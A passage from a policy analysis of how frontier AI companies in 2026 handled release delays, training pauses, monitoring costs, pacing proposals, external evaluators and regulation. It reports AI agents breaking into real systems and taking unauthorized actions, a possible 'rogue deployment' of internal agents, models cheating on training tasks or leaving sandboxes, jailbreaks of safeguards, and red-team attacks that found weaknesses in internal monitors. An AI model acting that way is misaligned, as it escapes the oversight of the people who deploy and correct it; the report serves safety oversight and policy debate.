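- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- share information that supports this claim.

The duty to announce the change is valuable because critics could respond while it still mattered. But the test of whether an adjustment meaningfully increases overall risk is a test of marginal risk, so each of a series of small adjustments could pass even if their combined effect would not. Staying more protective than the other developer is also easy if that developer has almost no safeguards.

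Google's approach is vaguer. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some measures benefit society much less if only one company takes them. Under the current version, Google can take rival models into account when deciding whether to accept a misuse risk. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing this than an adjustment that a company has to announce.

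### The case for speed

Competition is a bigger problem because waiting can also do harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, each month's delay in getting it to patients would mean about 10,000 preventable deaths. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to delay without good cause. However, holding back a single model for a month would rarely delay a treatment by a month, because clinical trials take years and scientists can use other models in the meantime.

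A company that counts only the risk its model adds to that of rival models should count benefits the same way. It can't consistently claim that its model adds little danger because rivals have similar ones, and also that patients would suffer greatly if it delayed release. If the rival models are good substitutes, both the added danger and the harm to patients from a delay are small.

Defenders need strong models more urgently, since they have to fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, includes defence against cyber threats among the reasons to keep building smarter AI. The need for defence supports giving defenders early access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It is a weaker reason for a general release, which would also help attackers. OpenAI adds that competition gives people choice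 and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated, which is a fair objection to letting one or two careful companies control the technology.

Competition with China also enters the decision. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient. One reason Amodei gives against stopping is the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, Amodei also believes that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. On that view, American companies can still wait, but rivalry with China limits how long they can do so.

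### Proposals for slowing down together

In the September essay, Amodei argued that companies should pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

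Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent such behaviour. Current models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in order. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator access on its own. This was a sensible place to start, because companies are unlikely to keep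 to a shared limit if they can't check that their rivals are too.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in US companies. Karpf was more suspicious and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

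Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may break it even if their aim is safety. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies can have good safety reasons for a limit that also protects them from challengers, so it would be better for a government to set it than for the leading companies to negotiate it among themselves.

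In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. If a company produced such a model every four months, its researchers would have to work with the previous one for half to three quarters of that time. The company could still sell the new model, so customers would lose little.

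Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this hopelessly inadequate and compared the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little. The comparison is apt if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei presumably thinks developers can at least partly tell by testing their models as they go.

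OpenAI has proposed limits on the models themselves. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles from the November 30 post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

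For a shared measure, OpenAI favours perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

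A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A better model might give each correct word a probability of 1 in 5, for a perplexity of 5.

Developers can calculate a model's perplexity during pretraining, before they know what the model will be able to do, which makes it attractive for an early limit. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The companies would also need test passages that none of them had trained on.

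Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes concluded that the proposal amounted to no limits, which is a fair description of what OpenAI has specified so far but too harsh on the principle. OpenAI did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Since Pachocki had already reported that monitoring models' reasoning was becoming less reliable, that limit may not be far off. Getting every frontier developer to agree on a limit will be difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* pointed out.

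Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that American companies can solve the problem even if they all agree. The group believes making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. It wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate a slowdown, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. Under its plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

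Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the American lead might cover most of that time. If it takes many years, a slowdown in the US alone would use up the lead before the research was done. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, which is a reason to start negotiating before the answer is known.

The Toda Peace Institute also argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough. It recommends a United Nations process on verification that draws on experience with arms control, where rivals have had to check on each other despite little trust. Verification may also influence what countries agree to limit. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block a model until its safeguards catch up. Lifland also expects disputes over whether a model is safe enough to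 be unavoidable with current methods. Inspectors from rival countries would probably find it easier to agree on how many chips a data centre contains than on whether a model is safe enough.

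## What delays, limited releases and pauses have involved and cost

Until developers or governments agree on shared limits, each company decides for itself how much to hold back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried most of the options between full release and no release, and enough information is now public to roughly estimate the benefits and drawbacks of some of them.

### The options between full release and none

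| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Public misuse, while staff improve the safeguards | Theft, and accidents inside the company | Lost revenue, and benefits that reach users later |
| Releasing to selected users | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by the selected users, and harmful actions by the model itself | Everyone else goes without, even for harmless work |
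| Reducing abilities for most users | Misuse of the most dangerous abilities | Jailbreaks | Blocked legitimate work, especially in security |
| Stronger monitoring | Harmful activity that lasts long enough for someone to stop it | Very fast actions, and those the monitor misses | Computing power, and interrupted tasks |
| Pausing training | Accidents during training, and the arrival of stronger models | Everything that existing models can do | Slower research |
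| Waiting before using a new model for research | Rapid self-improvement | Misuse by customers, and theft | Researchers work with an older model |

Keeping a model from customers can limit some dangers, but it does not stop any hidden flaw from spreading through the code and data the model produces inside the company. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's staff were "heavily" using Model 2, the strong internal model that the company had no plan to release, for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so it was not withholding the model as a safety measure.

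A delay also has little lasting effect unless people use the time. A model released a month late with the same safeguards is about as dangerous as it would have been on the original date. The main exception is when people outside the company can prepare. For example, they can reduce the risk of hacking by fixing the flaws a model would exploit.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied on that exception in April. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical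 software.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long. A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and fixing a flaw usually takes longer than finding one because someone has to write the repair, test it and get it to every user. When it made the announcement, Anthropic had to keep the details of many flaws secret because their repairs were not ready.

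Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, because it sets the model's price, which was then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The larger loss, which is harder to estimate, fell on scientists, small businesses and everyone else outside the programme, who went without the model even though most of them had no interest in hacking.

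Two months later, Anthropic moved from restricting who could use a model this capable to restricting what most people could do with one. On June 9 it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which had abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview but strict safeguards on biology and hacking, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A small number of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards. Anthropic had planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, which was sensible because a failure there would do less damage.

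The arrangement depends on how hard it is to jailbreak Fable, the public version. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic considered the unguarded version too dangerous for the public. If users can easily jailbreak Fable, it carries much of the same danger. The US government restricted Fable over this concern within days, reportedly after Amazon researchers found such a jailbreak.

Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and Fable's release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety. Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier date, when the model was in use only inside the company.

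Limited access has become a lasting arrangement for the most dangerous abilities. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. The programme should reach more defenders than a list of invited partners could, but each approved account is another that an attacker could steal or an insider misuse.

### How OpenAI held back Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra combined almost every measure in the table in about six weeks.

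| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After July 20 | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before resuming it |
| Between then and August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
| August 6–7 | Concluded overnight that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, announced this the next day, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
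| August 18 | Described the training pause and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run, while still holding back some smaller experiments |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Began releasing Astra, with its most advanced hacking functions limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI paused training mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in, while the August 7 restrictions followed from Astra's test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the expected delay, and said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April but had not announced a slowdown in developing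 the model.

OpenAI explained in its September 1 announcement that the large run held until August 28 was for future versions of Astra. Holding it back therefore delayed those versions, and the weeks it was held do not count toward the delay of Astra's September release.

The pause was also partial. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work into its more secure systems. This is a good way to run a pause, because stopping everything would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to restart safely.

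### The cost of OpenAI's measures

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts consulted by Fortune in early August estimated that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini cautioned that the full amount OpenAI spent was unknown.

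The most informative published figure is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it. If a set of tests takes 100 units of computing power to run, monitoring adds about 20. A research team with a fixed budget of 100 units would have to cut the tests to about 83 units, leaving about 17 for monitoring.

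The 20% increase applies only to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's whole computing bill. If that work made up half of the company's computing, the whole bill would rise by about 10%. OpenAI added that the cost varied substantially between kinds of training and testing.

Monitoring also lasts longer than a pause. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". That cost grows with every task customers run, while the cost of a two-week pause doesn't depend on how popular the model becomes. A company under commercial pressure may therefore find it easier to announce another pause than to keep paying for good monitoring.

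### Caution and speed in the 27 days

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might be at the Critical level. This was arguably cautious, because OpenAI acted the day after it found it could not rule out Critical, rather than waiting for proof, which would have been easier. It also withheld the most dangerous functions from ordinary users at launch.

The end of the process looks more hurried, with only two days between the Critical rating and the release. OpenAI published some test results with the rating but didn't publish the details of its safeguard and alignment testing until the system card came out at launch. Outside experts who had not tested the model therefore had almost no chance to examine the evidence and object before the release. Some of those who had tested it had very short deadlines.

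Astra's safeguards took longer than those 27 days to build. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against malicious hacking since February, when it released its first model rated High. The August finding delayed the release by 27 days at most, and probably by less, because some of that time would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. Astra was unfinished on August 7, and OpenAI had not announced a release date.

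After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic took more than twice as long as OpenAI did with Astra to release a comparable model to the public, and Astra was probably better at hacking. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic may have had more work to do on its filters. But it suggests that OpenAI could have waited longer without losing its place at the frontier.

OpenAI reacted to the warning quickly and carefully, then moved too fast once it decided the safeguards were good enough. A few more weeks would have let the AI Security Institute finish testing how well people could monitor Astra. This mattered because OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a backup. Selected defenders could have had early access in the meantime, so the delay would mainly have reduced OpenAI's revenue and kept users with no urgent need for the model waiting.

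### Anthropic's pauses in spring and summer

Anthropic's first large slowdown of 2026 came before the summer's break-ins. In early April, its security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers rotated out of training work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

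If the 150 engineers were away for an average of two months, Anthropic gave up about 25 engineer-years of their usual work (150 × 2 ÷ 12). Anthropic did not publish the average, so this figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that moving staff can be a larger sacrifice than a short delay to one model. Moving staff can also do more good, because extra time is of limited use to a security team that is too small.

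That same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which its models train. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them. The freeze lasted about a month, while staff rebuilt the system and tested the tasks. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as broken tasks or ones a model could pass by cheating, and restored those environments only after fixing them. The company could still work on its models, so the freeze was much narrower than stopping training. It was still a good choice, because flawed tasks can teach models to cheat.

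Anthropic argued in its Risk Report of August 14 that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a public split between OpenAI, which was slowing down, and Anthropic, which was not. Less than two weeks after that article, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work following the July incidents. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company had since resumed most of this activity.

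The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause its riskiest training tasks without pausing its most capable models. But for much of August, outsiders comparing the two companies did not know about Anthropic's pause, so they could not credit the company for it and rivals could not respond to it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of the one-off decisions made so far.

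### Anthropic's November measures

On November 30, Amodei announced a broader set of restrictions. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. The summer pauses, by contrast, began after models had broken into real systems.

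*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also described a pause on general releases of new frontier models until misuse filters improve, and limits on one model's internal use until staff have tested it further. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security projects. It had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely in recent months.

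These autumn transfers probably affect the pace of progress more directly than those in April did, because Anthropic took people away from the teams that make its models more capable. The spring effort relied mostly on product engineers, so it mainly took time away from new features for customers.

So far the commercial cost appears small. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so its customers already had new models when it paused further releases. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, since many other things move a newly listed stock, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down. The cost could rise quickly if the release pause lasted for months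 and a rival launched a much better model.

Anthropic has been vague about when the restrictions will end. Amodei may extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Ending the release pause depends on better filters, but the company has not published how good they need to be. A condition is better than a fixed date because a company can't meet it just by waiting. But without a published standard, Anthropic could declare either condition met whenever competition put it under pressure to move faster. The exit conditions it set for its teams in April would be a good model if they were as strict as it says.

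Some readers also doubted that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend the computing power on their later training anyway. Nobody outside the company can easily rule this out. If it is true, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it appears, but the security work would be just as valuable because it would still come before there was a stronger model to steal.

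### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese models by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that.

Another way to judge six weeks is by how much AI usually improves in that time. METR estimated in November that the length of task a leading model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so the expected growth is:

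2^(1.38 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.3

If leading models could complete 20-hour tasks at the start of the six weeks, the trend would take them to about 26-hour tasks by the end. Halting all progress during that time would therefore prevent an increase of about 30% in task length.

Lifland estimates that the delay will achieve far less. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, equivalent to a 1% to 2% difference in task length on METR's trend. The forecasters think their model somewhat underestimates the effect, but double their figure would still be less than a week.

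The two figures differ because they measure different things. The factor of 1.3 is how far the field normally moves in six weeks, and it would measure the delay's effect only if all progress stopped. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive if one company starts one pretraining run late and carries on with its other research. In those six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can improve their methods, run smaller experiments and continue training existing models. When the large run begins in January, it can use what they have learned, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

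Amodei accepts part of this, writing that continued smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. This may not contradict the forecast, because the next model could arrive several weeks late while a more dangerous one a few generations later arrives almost on time, since research never stopped. But if Amodei meant that Anthropic's overall progress will fall several weeks behind, the forecasters disagree, since their estimate of 2 to 3 days is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks.

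If the forecast is right and Anthropic can make up nearly all the lost time, it also gives up little of its long-term lead by waiting, although it may still lose some sales. The six-week delay does little to slow AI down, and the more distant dangers may arrive only days later than they otherwise would. But security staff still get the full six weeks to protect the weights before pretraining of the next model begins. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what they fix by January.

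### Waiting before a model improves its successors

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could slow progress more than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter. During those 14 days, staff are not allowed to use a model that "advances the frontier" of capabilities to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project estimated how much such a rule would delay two milestones if it lasted 14 days, and if it lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation.

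| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They are larger than the estimate for the pretraining delay because the wait applies to each new model and interferes with recursive self-improvement. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which the post calls generous. A company that decided most of its updates did not advance the frontier would lose much less time.

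Häggström did a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. This is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimates for a 14-day rule, largely because Häggström assumed, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits. In reality, researchers would keep working with the previous model.

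Anthropic should lose little research output. If the company trained a new frontier model every four months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 11% of the time. If each model made them 20% more productive than the last, they would lose roughly 2% of their output. The 60-day version would reduce their output by about 10%, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that applies to competitors too.

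Staff can also use the 14-day wait to study the new model and test its alignment before it works on its successor, because Anthropic's promise covers only research meant to improve capabilities. These forecasts don't measure that possible benefit. Fourteen days is long enough to notice a model that often cheats on tests or tries to leave its sandbox, but it may be too short to catch one that misbehaves only during projects lasting several weeks.

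## How outsiders check the procedures and what the law requires

Anthropic will end its November restrictions when it is satisfied with its own progress, and everyone else has to take its word for that. Outsiders who want more assurance can ask whether the company followed its procedure, whether the procedure is good, and whether its conclusion about this particular model is right.

The answers to these questions can differ. OpenAI could have followed every step of its Preparedness Framework and still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the framework does not cover sycophancy. A company could also skip a required step and be right that its model was safe. Most current checks help answer one of these questions fairly well but the others poorly.

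| Check | Question it mainly answers | What the checker sees | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance review | Did the company follow its procedure? | Records of the company's process | The company |
| Staff reporting channel | Did the company follow its procedure? | Whatever the employee knows | The company, unless the employee goes outside |
| Comparative index | Is the procedure good? | Public documents and survey answers | The organisation that publishes the index |
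| External review of a Risk Report | Is the conclusion right? | The report with few or no redactions | The reviewer, subject to the company's redactions and sometimes its veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Is the conclusion right? | Much of what the company's own risk staff see | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions |

Outside capability tests help answer the last question, but only for the abilities they cover. METR (2026), for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

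### Checking compliance from inside

Anthropic commits to hiring a third party about once a year to review whether it kept the main procedural promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The review covers only procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could easily confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust received it. Promises that depend on judgement are harder to check. Under the 30-day rule for internal models, for example, a reviewer can confirm that staff considered whether a model's risks had grown significantly, but would have more trouble confirming that they decided correctly. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review.

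Employees can notice problems that outside reviewers would not find in documents, such as a filter left switched off. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who can receive these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those Anthropic has not substantiated. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

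At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could object if the public version were misleading. But they raise their concerns within the company. If a report reveals a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board but can choose whether to tell the public.

A company's conduct can also weaken its written policies. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

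### An external review of a Risk Report

Anthropic has to get an external review only if the Trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Before the Trust gained that power in April, Williams and Freund thought the conditions were so narrow that Anthropic would mostly be reviewing its own work. They suggested that Anthropic commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage more organisations to start doing these reviews.

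When a review is required, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must say whether they agree with the redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

External reviewers receive the report only after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so a critical review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

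METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in the February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. The argument was based mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had the power to veto the review.

The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether every employee thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

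Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that questioning only the people who gave alarming answers could bias the results, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

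METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument that the lack of full automation was enough to keep the risk low. METR said that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could accelerate dramatically even with people still choosing the direction of research.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would therefore think much too highly of Anthropic's reasoning.

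The review led to a correction. METR wrote a second version to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the missing answer. But METR started its official review on March 6 and published it on May 8. In between, Anthropic announced the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Reviews of the August report took longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out 67 days after the report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's review of the automated research section took 83 days and drew on far more private data. The August report covered models as of July 15, and Anthropic had released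 newer ones before either review came out.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only a report depends on the company to choose the evidence. In October, Anthropic began to reduce this problem by giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment and workspace. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) described their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and added that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

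Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with other organisations under discussion. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. It links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did for most of the key evidence in METR's study of research acceleration, though METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Readers of such a study have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but readers still can't check the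 reasoning.

METR had tried a broader arrangement earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The Hugging Face attack four months later suggests the warning was justified.

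The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact private information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that because it needed their cooperation, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A company can find another evaluator more easily than an evaluator can find another frontier developer, so this pressure will probably continue until a law guarantees evaluators access.

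Evaluators can also test a company's defences directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that it had carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research and had again found new weaknesses. These exercises are some of the most useful checks available, because staff can fix what the testers find.

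Giving outsiders access creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets will be an attractive target, and its security team is unlikely to be as large as the developers' teams.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests in addition to access, EconoTimes reported.

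### Comparing companies from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. It sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score.

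| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials with people, outside testing and bug bounties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade, but OpenAI narrowly led because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers.

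The grades are more useful for finding large gaps than for ranking the leaders. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so two of them could read the same evidence and give different grades. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that does good work without disclosing it may look the same as one that does none.

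Some indicators also measure openness or agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies get credit for answering its survey. Another indicator is whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a careful developer might reasonably refuse to sign.

The index is more useful as a critique of procedures. In it, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, staff use a model widely, and that the company stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute published the index in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment is based on earlier evidence, so it doesn't reflect the break-in or the improvements that followed.

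### The laws in California, New York and Europe

A developer can ignore a bad grade, but it must follow the law wherever it does business. Two of the three main laws are now in effect.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
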